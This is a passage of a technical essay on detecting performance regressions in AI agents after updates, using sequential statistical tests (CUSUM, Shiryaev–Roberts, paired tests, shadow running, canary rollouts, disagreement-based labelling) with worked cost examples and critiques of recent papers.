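| Equal split over 26 updates | 520 | 141 | 146 | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm in those 26 updates |
| Spending series, 1st update | 33 | 79 | 84 | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm, however many updates follow |
| Spending series, 26th update | about 22,200 | 225 | 231 | The same |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 10,000 | 207 | 130 | At least 10,000 tasks until a false alarm, on average |

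By the closer estimate, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is slightly faster than the equal split, because summing many tests gives it a lead of nearly four units of log-evidence. To first order, it looks much slower. It also still detects regressions that begin in the middle of a version's life, when a plain e-process has already built up a deficit.

Its disadvantage is that the frequency of false alarms depends on traffic. If each version handles 400 tasks, the agent completes 10,400 tasks a year and the owner can expect at most about one false alarm. If each version handles 4,000 tasks, the limit at the same threshold is about ten a year. The plain e-process with a threshold of 20 has a limit of 1.3 a year in both cases. The two methods have the same limit when each version handles 500 tasks.

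An average run length is also a natural guarantee for an owner who investigates each false alarm and then restarts the statistic. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) analyses this repeated use. For a change that comes after a long period of such monitoring, the procedure has asymptotically the shortest average detection delay among those with the same mean time between false alarms. The result assumes known distributions, so for an agent it supports the choice of statistic but does not guarantee a particular delay.

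All these guarantees depend on the assumptions behind the e-process. When a corresponding assumption failed in Han and colleagues' experiments, a Shiryaev–Roberts detector with a threshold of 10,000 raised at least 193 alarms in each of 135 runs on unaltered data.

### Giving the statistic a head start

Most owners have more reason to suspect a regression just after an update than at other times, but resetting the CUSUM to zero doesn't account for this. In 1982, James Lucas and Ronald Crosier addressed a similar problem in factories, where a process that has just started or resumed after a repair may be faulty from the first item. They proposed starting the CUSUM at a positive value, called a head start, so that it needs less evidence to reach the threshold.

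*A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) reports simulations in which faults present from the beginning were detected faster, but faults that came much later were detected slightly more slowly. Detection of the later faults is slower because the threshold has to rise a little to keep the same average run length. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) defines the CUSUM's head start as any value from zero up to, but not including, the threshold.

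In the running example, the fitted CUSUM has a threshold of ln 70 = 4.25. Starting it halfway, at 2.12, cuts the average delay after a bad update from about 80 tasks to about 50. But the remaining distance is also about 2.12, or ln 8.4, so the evidence has to grow only by a factor of 8.4 to raise an alarm. The probability of this happening with a healthy agent is up to 12% at each reset, which would mean as many as three extra false alarms a year. A head start this large makes sense only if the detector has a high threshold or the owner rarely updates the agent.

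The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic makes false alarms easier to control. With a head start r, it begins at R₀ = r instead of zero and then updates as usual. While the agent is healthy, the expected value of R_t is therefore at most r + t. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) states that if nothing has changed and the distributions are known, R_t − t − r is a martingale with mean zero, like the running total of a fair game, so the expected value of R_t is exactly r + t.

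A bound on false alarms follows in two steps. Suppose the owner stops at the alarm or after n tasks, whichever comes first. The expected value of the statistic at that point is at most r + n. If the alarm came, the statistic is at least A, so the alarms alone contribute at least A times their probability to this expected value. Therefore

P(false alarm within n tasks of the reset) ≤ (r + n)/A.

With A = 10,000 and no head start, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 tasks is at most 10%. A head start of r = 100 raises that limit to 11%. Each reset with this head start adds r/A, or one percentage point, however long the version remains in service.

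By the first-order estimate, this head start halves the delay, from 207 tasks to ln(10,000/100)/0.0444, or about 104. The actual saving is smaller, because the statistic builds up part of this lead without help in the first tasks after a bad update. By the closer estimate, the head start reduces the delay from 130 tasks to about 98.

| Head start, with A = 10,000 | Added chance of a false alarm per reset, at most | Average delay after a bad update |
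|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | about 130 |
| 10 | 0.1 percentage points | about 120 |
| 100 | 1 percentage point | about 98 |
| 1,000 | 10 percentage points | about 55 |

The head start hardly affects the average run length if the test starts only once. *Optimal Design of the Shiryaev–Roberts Chart* (Polunchenko, 2016) gives a general lower bound of A − r, which is 9,900 tasks here, and a more accurate approximation in which each unit of head start shortens the run length by one task. With repeated resets, however, the effect accumulates. If updates come every m tasks and each adds a head start of r, the expected value of the statistic grows by at most 1 + r/m per task on average, and the average run length is at least (A − r)/(1 + r/m). With r = 100 and m = 1,000, this lower bound is 9,000 tasks.

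The same bound holds if the owner adds r to the running statistic at an update instead of replacing the old value with r. Adding r keeps any evidence that a problem began before the update, and it never delays the alarm. With this detector, the owner can therefore keep the head start without resetting the statistic.

Polunchenko computed the best head starts for normally distributed measurements. A well-chosen head start made the procedure nearly the fastest possible by Pollak's measure, and it helped more when the change was smaller. In the running example, a head start also saves more tasks when the regression is smaller. A head start of 100 saves about 75 tasks for a regression to 13%, with bets suited to it, and about 32 for a regression to 20%. But the delay for the regression to 13% is about 725 tasks, so the head start shortens it by only a tenth.

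### How large the head start should be

Theorists usually choose the head start r so that the detection delay is the same for a change at the start as for one much later. In an example in *Third-order Asymptotic Optimality of the Generalized Shiryaev-Roberts Changepoint Detection Procedures* (2010), with an average run length of about 100, this r was only 1.98. *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution* (2009) solves one case exactly and finds r = √(1 + A) − 1, which would be about 99 for a threshold A of 10,000. That is close to the 100 used above, but the formula applies to a different data distribution, and the paper proves the procedure optimal only for average run lengths below about 2.2.

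These rules compensate for the statistic having had no time to rise to its usual level after being reset to zero. They assume that a regression is no more likely at the reset than at any other time. An owner who has seen updates cause regressions should drop that assumption and set the head start to reflect the higher risk.

In the gambling picture, each task adds one unit of money to bet, and a head start of 100 adds 100 units at the update. This amounts to assuming that a regression is about 100 times as likely to start at the update as at any other task.

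In Shiryaev's model, a regression begins at any given task with a small probability h, and h × R_t is approximately the odds that the agent has already regressed. If h = 1/10,000, a head start of 100 means odds of 1 to 100, which matches an owner's expectation that about one update in 100 will be bad. An alarm at 10,000 means even odds. An owner who has seen 2 bad updates in 20 would need a head start of about 1,000 for the same h, and would have to accept up to ten percentage points of extra false-alarm risk at each reset.

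Different updates can have different head starts. The owner might give a new model 1,000 and a spelling correction in the system prompt 10. The owner has to set each value before seeing any results, because choosing it after the first few tasks have gone badly would invalidate the bound.

### Versions that do not last long enough

So far each version has lasted long enough for its test to finish. Some agents change several times a week, so a test that resets at every update may never reach its threshold. In the running example, four failures in a row multiply the evidence by 16, so a test with a threshold of 20 can't raise an alarm within four tasks. With the equal split's threshold of 520, the test needs at least ten tasks.

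The table gives the chance that a plain e-process detects a regression to 20% before the next update replaces the bad version.

| Tasks handled by the version | Threshold 20 | Threshold 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | under 1% |
| 50 | 47% | about 7% |
| 100 | about 78% | about 35% |
| 200 | about 95% | about 79% |

Frequent updates thus make regressions harder to detect, because each version supplies less evidence and a budget divided among more updates requires more of it. Only a very large rise in failures is easy to catch in so short a time. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, monitored agents over sequences of 24 tasks. Deliberate attacks, not model updates, caused an average of 12 violations per sequence when no monitor intervened. One monitor stopped 45 of 48 attacked sequences and raised no alarm in 48 sequences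 without active attacks.

For short-lived versions, average delay is the wrong measure, since an alarm raised after the version has been replaced is of little use. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, instead measure the probability that a detector stops within a fixed window after the change, for a given average run length. The best procedure by this measure uses a truncated Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. With a constant threshold, this statistic is close to optimal once the window grows beyond ln(average run length) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the running example, an average run length of 10,000 gives a window of 207 tasks. A version that lasts 50 tasks is much shorter than this, and no choice of statistic will make detection reliable.

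*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) studies changes that end after an unknown time. It derives an upper bound on the chance of a false alarm and a lower bound on the chance of detection for a CUSUM limited to a window of recent observations. It treats the false-alarm bound as more important in practice, especially where security is critical. An owner could set the window to the usual lifetime of a version, but would then have to accept the resulting chance of detection.

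The harm from a missed regression depends on whether the next update repairs it. A regression that lasts for 50 tasks causes about five extra failures, so the owner loses little if the next update happens to fix it. If the fault survives from version to version, both the extra failures and the evidence for the fault keep accumulating. A Shiryaev–Roberts statistic that runs across updates without a reset would detect the fault after about 130 tasks, in the third version.

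Frequent head starts lower the limit on the average run length. With A = 10,000, r = 100 and an update every 50 tasks, it falls to 9,900/3, or 3,300 tasks. An owner who makes many small updates should therefore give each one a much smaller head start.

### Choosing the threshold and the head start

The threshold and the head start both affect the tradeoff between the cost of false alarms and the cost of delayed detection, so the owner can choose them together. Let T and U be the numbers of tasks and updates in a year. A fraction q of updates cause a regression, and a regression begins without a recorded update with probability h per task. Each false alarm costs C, and an ongoing regression costs c per task, where c is the increase in the failure rate times the cost of a failure.

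Each further unit of log-evidence that the detector demands delays the alarm by 1/0.0444 tasks, or about 22.5, and so costs g = c/0.0444 per regression. Write a for 1/A, the false-alarm risk per task, and b for r/A, the risk added at each update. To first order, the part of the yearly cost that depends on these choices is

C(aT + bU) − g(hT ln a + qU ln b).

The first term is the loss from false alarms and the second is the loss from delay. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives a = gh/C and b = gq/C. The threshold is therefore A = C/(gh) and the head start is r = q/h. The head start is the prior suspicion described above, the chance of a regression at an update divided by the chance at an ordinary task.

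In practice, the owner can proceed as follows.

1. Count the tasks and updates in a year, and estimate q and h from the record of past regressions.
2. Estimate the cost of a failed task and of a false alarm.
3. Compute g, then A and r.
4. Compare ln(A/r)/0.0444, the first-order delay after a bad update, with the number of tasks a version usually handles. If versions are replaced sooner than that, let the statistic run across updates and add the head start without a reset.

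Suppose the agent is updated 26 times a year and handles 400 tasks between updates, so U = 26 and T = 10,400. Two of its last 20 updates were bad, which gives q = 10%. About four regressions a year begin without a recorded update, so h is 1 in 2,600. A failed task costs $50, so a regression that raises the failure rate from 10% to 20% costs $5 per task, or $2,000 if nobody notices it before the next update. A false alarm costs $1,000 in engineers' time and postponed work.

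Then g is about $113, the threshold is about 23,000 and the head start is 260. Each update adds at most 1.1 percentage points of false-alarm risk. The owner can expect at most 0.75 false alarms a year. The expected detection delay is about 100 tasks after a bad update and about 150 tasks for a regression that begins at another time. Since 100 tasks is well below the 400 between updates, most bad updates will trigger an alarm before the next update arrives.

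The estimates needn't be precise. Doubling the threshold while keeping the head start at 260 would save about $370 a year in false alarms but add about $515 in delays, for a net loss of about $145. Halving the threshold would lose about $230 a year. A threshold ten times too low would lose about $5,000 a year, compared with about $1,000 for one ten times too high.

The formula for b also gives the false-alarm cost at which each simpler remedy would be right. For this agent, that cost is about $225 for testing every update at an uncorrected 5%, and about $5,900 for the equal split's 0.19%. A false alarm might cost that much if it took the agent out of service for a day.

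Now suppose updates arrive every 50 tasks, with the same traffic and the same number of bad updates. There are then 208 updates a year, and q falls to 1.25%. The threshold stays at 23,000 because h and the costs haven't changed, but the head start drops to about 33. Detecting a bad update takes about 130 tasks on average, and two versions last only 100, so the owner should let the statistic run across updates and add 33 at each one.

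## Comparing the new version with the old one on the same work

The monitors described so far compare a new version with a fixed baseline failure rate of 10%, which makes sense only while the tasks stay about equally hard. Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and it fails 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 10%. If the share of hard tasks grows to 60%, the overall rate rises to 20% and the monitor raises an alarm, although the agent hasn't changed. The monitor could also miss a real regression. If an update doubled both failure rates but only easy tasks arrived afterwards, the overall rate would still be 10%.

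The alternative is to run both versions over the same period and test the difference in their failure rates, so that harder tasks affect both. The null hypothesis is then that the new version fails no more often than the old one. The owner can use this test to judge whether the update made the agent worse, but still needs the baseline to judge whether the agent is good enough. If the old version failed 20% of its tasks, a new version that also failed 20% would pass.

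### A paired test of two agents

Suppose the agent either approves or denies each refund request, and only one of those answers is correct. The old version is wrong on 10% of requests and the new one on 20%. Both versions process every request, and their answers differ on 15%.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 77.5% | 12.5% |
| Old version wrong | 2.5% | 7.5% |

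Requests that both versions get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the difference in failure rates. The difference of ten percentage points comes entirely from requests that only one version gets right (12.5% minus 2.5%). The psychologist Quinn McNemar built a test on this observation in 1947.

If the new version is no worse than the old one, it will be wrong in at most half of the disagreements. In the example it is wrong in five out of six. A disagreement that the new version gets wrong therefore multiplies the evidence by (5/6)/(1/2), or 1.67, and one that the old version gets wrong multiplies it by (1/6)/(1/2), or 0.33. Agreements leave the evidence unchanged. The log-evidence grows by an average of 0.243 per disagreement, so reaching the threshold of 20 takes about 12 disagreements, or about 82 tasks.

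A fresh test against the known 10% baseline takes about 67 tasks. The paired test is a little slower because it doesn't assume the old version's failure rate, but someone has to find the correct answer for only 12 tasks instead of 67.

The speed of the paired test depends on the two versions failing on the same tasks. If they handled separate requests and the owner matched the results at random, 26% of the pairs would differ, and the new version would have failed in only 69% of those. Collecting the same amount of evidence would then require about 152 tasks per version.

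Random variation in an agent's behaviour, which Usama and Qadir found even in an unchanged chat model, can make the two versions get different results on the same task. These chance disagreements go against each version equally often, so they don't bias the test, but they make a real difference between the versions harder to detect. The owner can measure how often they occur by running the old version twice on the same tasks.

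### Replaying a fixed set of tasks

The simplest way to obtain pairs is a release test in which both versions run on stored tasks with known answers.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes running each version many times on fixed scenarios and returning a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict matters because small samples are often not enough to support a pass or a fail. If an agent must pass 85% of its runs and passes 45 out of 50, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is about 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same 90% pass rate, the agent would need about 200 runs to receive a pass verdict.

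AgentAssay detects regressions by comparing the two pass rates as separate samples, which loses the advantage of pairing. Its sample-size formula gives about 155 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting the running example's regression. A paired test with 15% disagreement would need about 90.

The rule for declaring a regression requires both a statistically significant difference and an observed drop of at least δ, the smallest drop the owner cares about. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be smaller than δ about half the time, however many runs there are, so the rule can't reach the detection probability claimed in the paper for a drop of δ. An owner who wants to catch a ten-point drop should set δ well below ten points.

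Bhardwaj estimates that testing a complex agent on 50 scenarios with 100 runs each, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. Wald's sequential test needs fewer runs. For a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, Bhardwaj reports an average of 52 runs for a healthy agent and 34 for a regressed one, compared with 109 for a fixed-size test. However, the paper's formulas give about 54 runs in both cases, so the test saves about half the runs.

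Bhardwaj's experiments covered five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and programming), with 7,605 runs costing $227. The software compared pass rates and "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise the tools, reasoning and output of each run as a short list of numbers. Fingerprints detected 86% of changes where pass rates detected none. But a different fingerprint shows only that the agent behaves differently, and many harmless updates change behaviour.

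*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) scores every step of a run, because an early mistake often spreads to later steps. A language model judges each step, and a graph records which steps depend on which. On 150 runs that people had also assessed, this method found 89% of the 195 faulty steps, compared with 41% for a judge that saw only the final output. Part of this gap arises because the second judge could not see the earlier steps. Scoring every step without the graph found 67%.

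To check an update, AgentEval runs the same test cases on the old and new versions and applies a paired bootstrap test, which resamples the score differences many times to estimate how easily chance could produce the observed drop. Guo and colleagues simulated six kinds of update on three workflows. AgentEval detected 94% of the regressions, and 88% of the regressions it reported were real.

A four-month pilot with 18 engineers gave a less clear result. The system raised 23 alerts before release, and the teams judged 8 genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. That makes 35% of the alerts correct if the borderline ones count as false, and 87% if they count as genuine. The paper's summary counts all 23 as detected regressions.

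AgentEval saves money by running ten test cases first and continuing to the full set of a hundred or more only if those pass. If the old and new versions disagree on 15% of tasks, ten paired tasks contain only one or two disagreements on average, so this first check can catch only severe faults. Like any release test, the full set also misses problems that occur on tasks it doesn't include or in live servers.

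### Running the new version unseen

In shadow running, both versions receive customers' current tasks, but only the old version's answers and actions take effect. This tests the new version on real work without exposing customers to its failures. The owner pays to run two agents and still has to find out which answers were right.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Governed Capability Evolution*, using a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They created harmless and deliberately faulty versions of each skill, tested them in isolation, and then ran them in shadow mode. Over five random seeds, 60% of the detections came from the isolated tests and the other 40% from shadow mode. One type of fault, erratic retrying of actions, appeared only in shadow mode because it depended on the timing of live inputs.

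The researchers also estimated that, without the shadow stage, the share of activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour would rise from zero to 6.2%, while task success would barely change, from 67.7% to 67.2%. They derived these figures mostly from recorded runs instead of repeating the experiment. All the results depend on which faults the researchers chose to build, and the "live" inputs were simulated. The experiment shows that shadow running can expose faults that isolated tests miss, but the 40% figure does not indicate how many it would expose in a customer-service agent.

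An agent that takes actions is harder to shadow than a model that only answers questions. The old and new versions can't both send the same refund or edit the same customer's file, so the owner has to block the new version's actions or redirect them to a copy of the system. Once the new version acts differently from the old one, its situation no longer matches the real one, and no customer replies to what it writes. Shadow running can therefore miss failures that develop from the new version's own actions over a long task.

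### Rolling out to a share of the traffic

In a gradual rollout, also called a canary test, a small group of customers receives the new version while the rest keep the old one. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the update. This exposes customers to the new version's failures, but the comparison uses their real tasks, replies and files.

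*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) developed the sequential form of this test for Netflix's software releases. To catch problems early, Netflix's developers had been repeating tests meant for a single look at the data, which caused false alarms. An earlier system applied sequential tests to automated rollouts but compared only averages, while this test compares whole distributions. An update can lengthen the longest delays before a film starts without changing the average delay, and the customers with slow connections are the ones likely to leave. Similarly, an updated agent could take the same average time per task but occasionally get stuck for an hour.

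The method estimates, for each version, the share of measurements below every possible value and draws a band around that curve. After n measurements, the band extends above and below the curve by

ε_n(α) = 0.85·√[(ln ln(en) + 0.8·ln(1612/α))/n],

where e is the base of natural logarithms. With α/2 for each version, the chance that either band ever fails to contain its true curve is at most α, however often the developers look. The test reports a difference as soon as the two bands separate at any value. A second rule ends the trial in the new version's favour once the largest difference still compatible with the data is below a limit set by the developer.

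In one Netflix release, the test detected longer startup delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped playback on several types of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more. These cases were chosen for the paper as demonstrations, and they don't show how often the test misses a regression.

These times also depend on Netflix's enormous traffic. In the running example, with α at 5%, the bands for the two failure rates would typically separate only after about 3,200 tasks per version. The bands have to hold for every shape of distribution, so they are wider than necessary when each result is just a success or a failure. For such results, the betting test on randomly matched pairs needs about 152 tasks per version.

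The share of traffic sent to the new version determines how long this takes. If that share is 5%, collecting even the 67 results needed to test the new version against a known failure rate takes about 1,340 tasks in total. By then the new version has caused about seven extra failures, the same number as a full switch would cause while collecting 67 results. The small share helps most while people investigate. Over the next 1,000 tasks, a 5% rollout causes about five extra failures and a full switch causes about 100.

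The owner should assign each customer, rather than each task, to one version, because otherwise the version could change in the middle of a customer's project. Results from one customer tend to resemble each other, so 150 tasks from ten customers give less information than 150 from 150 customers. Comparing the versions during a rollout won't reveal a fault that affects both alike. A routing error like Anthropic's could send requests for either version to the wrong servers, and the difference between the groups would stay near zero while everyone's results got worse.

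### Switching everyone at once

After a full switch, the owner can compare the new version only with a baseline or with old results. A full switch is the cheapest method to run and produces new results fastest, but it exposes every customer to the new version, and a change in the tasks can hide a regression or look like one. The next table compares the four methods. Its task counts are the average number of tasks needed to multiply the evidence by 20 in the running example, with bets suited to each comparison.

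| Method | What the owner compares | Tasks needed | Main cost | Regressions it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Both versions on stored tasks | 82, run on both versions | Building the task set and running two agents on it | Problems outside the task set or in live servers |
| Shadow running | Both versions on current tasks | 82, run on both versions | Running two agents and isolating one of them | Failures that develop from the new version's own actions |
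| Gradual rollout, equal shares | Two groups of customers over the same period | 152 per version | Failures for some customers | Faults that affect both versions |
| Full switch | The new version and a known 10% baseline | 67 | Failures for all customers | Regressions hidden by easier tasks |

These methods work best in sequence. Replay removes the obviously bad versions at no risk to customers, shadow running tests the remaining ones on current work, and a rollout shows what happens when the new version's actions take effect.

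### Labelling only the disagreements

Labeling a task with its correct answer often takes a person's time, while running a second model takes only computing power. DISCERN, a procedure from *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), therefore runs both versions on the same traffic and requests labels only for some of the tasks on which they disagree.

Let D be the new version's loss on a task minus the old version's loss, and let A be 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they agree. If the loss depends only on the answer and the label, equal answers have equal losses, so D is zero whenever A is zero. The average difference Δ therefore satisfies

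Δ = E[D] = E[DA], and |Δ| ≤ Bρ,

where ρ is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when a failure counts as 1. Two versions that disagree on 0.5% of tasks can't differ by more than half a percentage point in their failure rates, whatever the correct answers are.

DISCERN's first tier uses no labels. It computes a confidence sequence for ρ and certifies the update as safe once B times the upper limit falls below the tolerance ε. If ρ is too large for that, the second tier labels a random sample of the disagreements. It labels each disagreement with probability π and counts each labeled result as D/π to make up for the ones it skips. A second confidence sequence then tracks Δ. DISCERN certifies the update if the whole interval lies below ε and reports a regression if the whole interval lies above zero. Both verdicts are correct when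 the loss is above zero but smaller than ε.

The probability of requesting a label may depend on the task, earlier results or a judge's suspicion, as long as it never falls below a fixed minimum. A bad judge can waste labels but can't invalidate the result. But the request must not depend on how the task turned out. If the owner labels a case because the customer complained, the sample contains too many failures and the guarantee no longer holds.

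The number of labels needed depends on the variance of D. With B equal to 1, the variance is at most ρ, because D is zero except on disagreements. Estimating Δ to within ε therefore takes on the order of ρ/ε² tasks. Uniform labelling requires a label for every task, while DISCERN requires labels only for the share ρ that are disagreements, which is on the order of ρ²/ε² labels.

Balachandran also proves lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors. For ρ = 15%, a tolerance of one percentage point and a 5% risk of error, there are cases where no valid method can certify a harmless update with fewer than about 120 labels on average. That minimum rises to about 795 for methods without access to the disagreements.

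The experiments replayed 785 pairs of real models on labelled data in more than 14,000 simulated streams, using most pairs in several audits. In the main set, with a tolerance of one point, 56% of 1,672 audits of harmless updates ended in a certificate without any labels. In the 163 audits where the disagreement rate was too high for the first tier, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, while uniform labelling needed 2,906. It detected injected regressions of at least two points within 5,000 items in 651 of 660 streams, after a median of 964 items. It raised no false alarms in the 2,406 streams where the new model was no worse.

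Most of these updates were much smaller changes than replacing the model inside an agent. In 715 of the 785 pairs, the researcher changed only a small classifier on top of a fixed model's features, and the typical harmless update altered at most 0.05% of the answers. The other 70 pairs were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and in some of these pairs the two versions gave different answers on as many as 31% of items. The 56% is therefore weak evidence of how many new releases of a large model would pass without labels.

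The measured label counts also don't confirm the ρ² rate directly. At a tolerance of one point, they grew in proportion to ρ, at about 20,000ρ labels, because a lower-order term in the formula still dominated. At that rate, certifying a harmless update with the refund agents' 15% disagreement would take about 3,000 labels, whereas detecting the ten-point regression in the paired example takes about 12.

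DISCERN can also divide one error budget among successive updates, using the spending series described earlier, so that the chance of any false verdict over the whole series is at most 5%. But even correctly certified updates can each lose just under one percentage point. The budget therefore does not rule out bio-creep, the gradual decline through many small accepted losses, although Balachandran says it does. The owner still has to compare new versions with an older reference from time to time.

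The condition on the loss is the largest limitation for agents. It holds for classification, such as choosing a department for a support request, and for exact answers, but not for open-ended work scored by a judge, which Balachandran excludes from the theory. Two agents asked to write the same program will almost never produce identical text, so ρ is close to 1 and the saving disappears. A judge may also give identical answers different scores, so agreement no longer guarantees a zero difference. Some agent tasks can be reduced to a comparable result, such as the amount refunded. DISCERN could apply to that result, but not to the politeness of the accompanying message.

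Changing traffic is a further problem because there is no longer a single Δ to estimate. In simulated streams with sudden bursts of different data, DISCERN's interval missed the moving average difference in about 16% of runs. With a restart every 2,000 items, only 6.5% of intervals missed the average for their own period, close to the intended 5%.

### When old results can replace the old version

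The owner does not need to run both versions if the old version's stored results still show how it would do on the new version's tasks. This is usually true in a replay, where the owner can pair the stored results with the new ones as long as the tasks, the judge, the tools and any outside data are the same. If a web page has disappeared, an agent that searches the web may fail a task that the old version passed earlier, even though the old version would also fail it today.

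With live traffic, the owner can adjust old results for a known change in the mix. In the example at the start of this section, the old version failed 5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If 60% of tasks are now hard, the owner should compare the new version's failure rate with an expected 20%, not 10%. The adjusted figure is only as precise as the old record. If the old version had handled just 200 hard tasks, uncertainty about its failure rate on them would alone give the adjusted figure a standard error of about two percentage points.

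The adjustment fails if the hard tasks have become harder, or if the records don't show each task's type. In either case, both versions have to run over the same period. They should also run over the same period when the suspected regression is small, since even a slight change in the tasks could explain it.

An inexpensive way to compare the versions is to keep a random 5% of customers on the old one after the switch. Of the next 10,000 tasks, about 500 would go to the old version, enough to estimate a 10% failure rate with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points if the tasks are independent. The customers on the old version have to wait for any improvements, and the comparison ends when the developer withdraws the old model.

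## Monitoring when updates are unannounced or continuous

Owners can reset a monitor or compare two versions only if they know that an update has happened, and customers who use a model through a provider's interface often don't. A common workaround is to compare the latest window of results with a baseline after every new result, but this brings back the problem of repeated looks. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies pipelines where a language model scores other models' answers, tried such a test at the 5% level on two datasets. The test raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. On streams with a real change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 cases on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other.

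### Starting a new test at every task

A detector can do without the date if it starts a new test at every task. In the gambling picture, let π_t be the money that the gambler stakes for the first time at task t. The total staked money then follows

S_t = (S_{t−1} + π_t) × f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t), with S₀ = 0.

If π_t is 1 at every task, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, whose threshold limits how often false alarms happen.

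The weighted detector described earlier instead divides a single unit of money among all the starts, so the amounts π_t add up to 1. It holds each start's share as cash until that start. The total of the staked money and the cash is an e-process, so a threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

If the owner divides one unit equally over a fixed period of 10,000 tasks, the staked money is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic divided by 10,000, so the statistic has to reach about 200,000 for the money to reach 20. If the owner instead stakes a fresh unit at every task, a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 tasks. The first arrangement's stronger guarantee therefore requires a threshold 20 times as high, which adds about 67 tasks of delay in the running example.

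Without a fixed period, the shares have to shrink as time passes. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, propose

π_s = ln 2 × [1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)],

which shrinks only slightly faster than 1/s. By the first-order estimate, the running example's regression then takes about 380 tasks to detect if it begins at task 10,000. The weights 1/(k(k + 1)) described earlier give about 480.

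Liu and colleagues monitor a model's inputs, so they don't need correct answers. Each input gets a score, such as the model's uncertainty about it, and the monitor ranks that score against those in a fixed reference dataset. Because the reference is only a sample, every bet includes a small deduction to cover the sample's possible error. A bet that stays open during a long healthy period keeps losing money to this deduction, whereas money in cash loses nothing. Liu and colleagues also don't assume a size for the shift, so each start divides its money over all constant bets. This lowers the log-evidence by at most another ln 201, or 5.3 units, over the first 100 observations.

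The restarting detector handles a long healthy period better than an earlier detector that uses the same tax but learns a single bet from the whole history. The two were about equally fast for immediate shifts in simulations. In a simulation where the average score rose by one standard deviation, the earlier detector's median delay was 24 observations for an immediate shift and 216 for a shift after 4,000 healthy observations. The restarting detector's delay grew by only about two to four observations each time the healthy period became 2.7 times as long. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, with a reference set of 1,000, the median delay was 51 images for the restarting detector and 245 for the earlier one.

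### What an announcement is worth

Liu and colleagues prove that a start at moment s with weight π_s costs ln(1/π_s) in log-evidence. The reason is simple for the running example. A test that begins with π_s instead of 1 must multiply its money by 20/π_s to reach 20, so it needs ln 20 + ln(1/π_s) units of log-evidence. At 0.0444 units per task, the second term adds

ln(1/π_s)/0.0444 tasks

to the delay. With one unit divided equally over 10,000 tasks, each start has a weight of 1/10,000 and the extra delay is about 207 tasks. If the owner knows the dates of the year's 26 updates but not which of them will do harm, each date can have a weight of 1/26, and the extra delay is about 73 tasks. An owner who stakes the whole unit on the right date has no extra delay.

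These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of knowing the date, because tests started just before and after the regression also contribute evidence. By the closer estimate used earlier for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, the evenly divided detector takes about 200 tasks in all, compared with 73 for a single test started on the right date. Knowing the date therefore saves about 125 tasks and avoids 12 to 13 extra failures. At $50 per failed task, this saves a little over $600 for each regression.

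The update date doesn't have to be exact. A test that starts 20 healthy tasks too early detects a regression about 17 tasks later than one that starts at the update. For an agent that handles 30 tasks a day, knowing the day of the update is therefore nearly as useful as knowing the exact time. A provider that refuses to describe its changes could still help its customers a good deal by publishing their dates.

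Most owners know only some of the update dates. They can put part of the unit on the recorded dates and spread the rest over all tasks. The next table assumes 26 recorded updates and 10,000 tasks a year. It shows the first-order delay beyond the 67 tasks that a test needs when it starts at the right moment.

| Division of the unit | Regression at a recorded update | Regression at any other moment |
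|---|---|---|
| All on the recorded dates | 73 | 73, plus 0.83 for each task since the last update |
| 90% on the dates, 10% spread over all tasks | 76 | 259 |
| 39% on the dates, 61% spread over all tasks | 94 | 219 |
| All spread over all tasks | 207 | 207 |

Setting aside 10% for unrecorded changes delays detection at a recorded update by only about three tasks. This reserve starts to speed up detection of unrecorded changes once a version has handled about 220 tasks, because by then the deficit in the test that began at the last update causes more delay than the reserve's small weight. The reserve is therefore needed for an agent that runs for months on a supposedly frozen version, but hardly needed for one whose version changes every few hundred tasks.

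The third row gives the shortest average delay for the owner in the earlier cost example, who expects 2.6 regressions a year at recorded updates and 4 at other times. The best division of the weight follows the same proportions, with 2.6/6.6, or 39%, on the recorded dates. Each recorded date then has 250 times the weight of an ordinary task. With the cost example's 10,400 tasks a year, the ratio would be 260, equal to the head start calculated there for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic.

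The owner can't know all of next year's update dates in advance, but can set aside the share of the betting capital meant for updates and bet part of it whenever an update notice arrives. The guarantee still holds as long as the size of each bet depends only on what the owner knew before the results being bet on came in.

### Testing whether the model has changed

Owners can also try to find the dates of unannounced updates by sending the model the same short requests at intervals and checking whether the answers have changed. Running a full benchmark each time is expensive. One project that did this every day for five commercial interfaces stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

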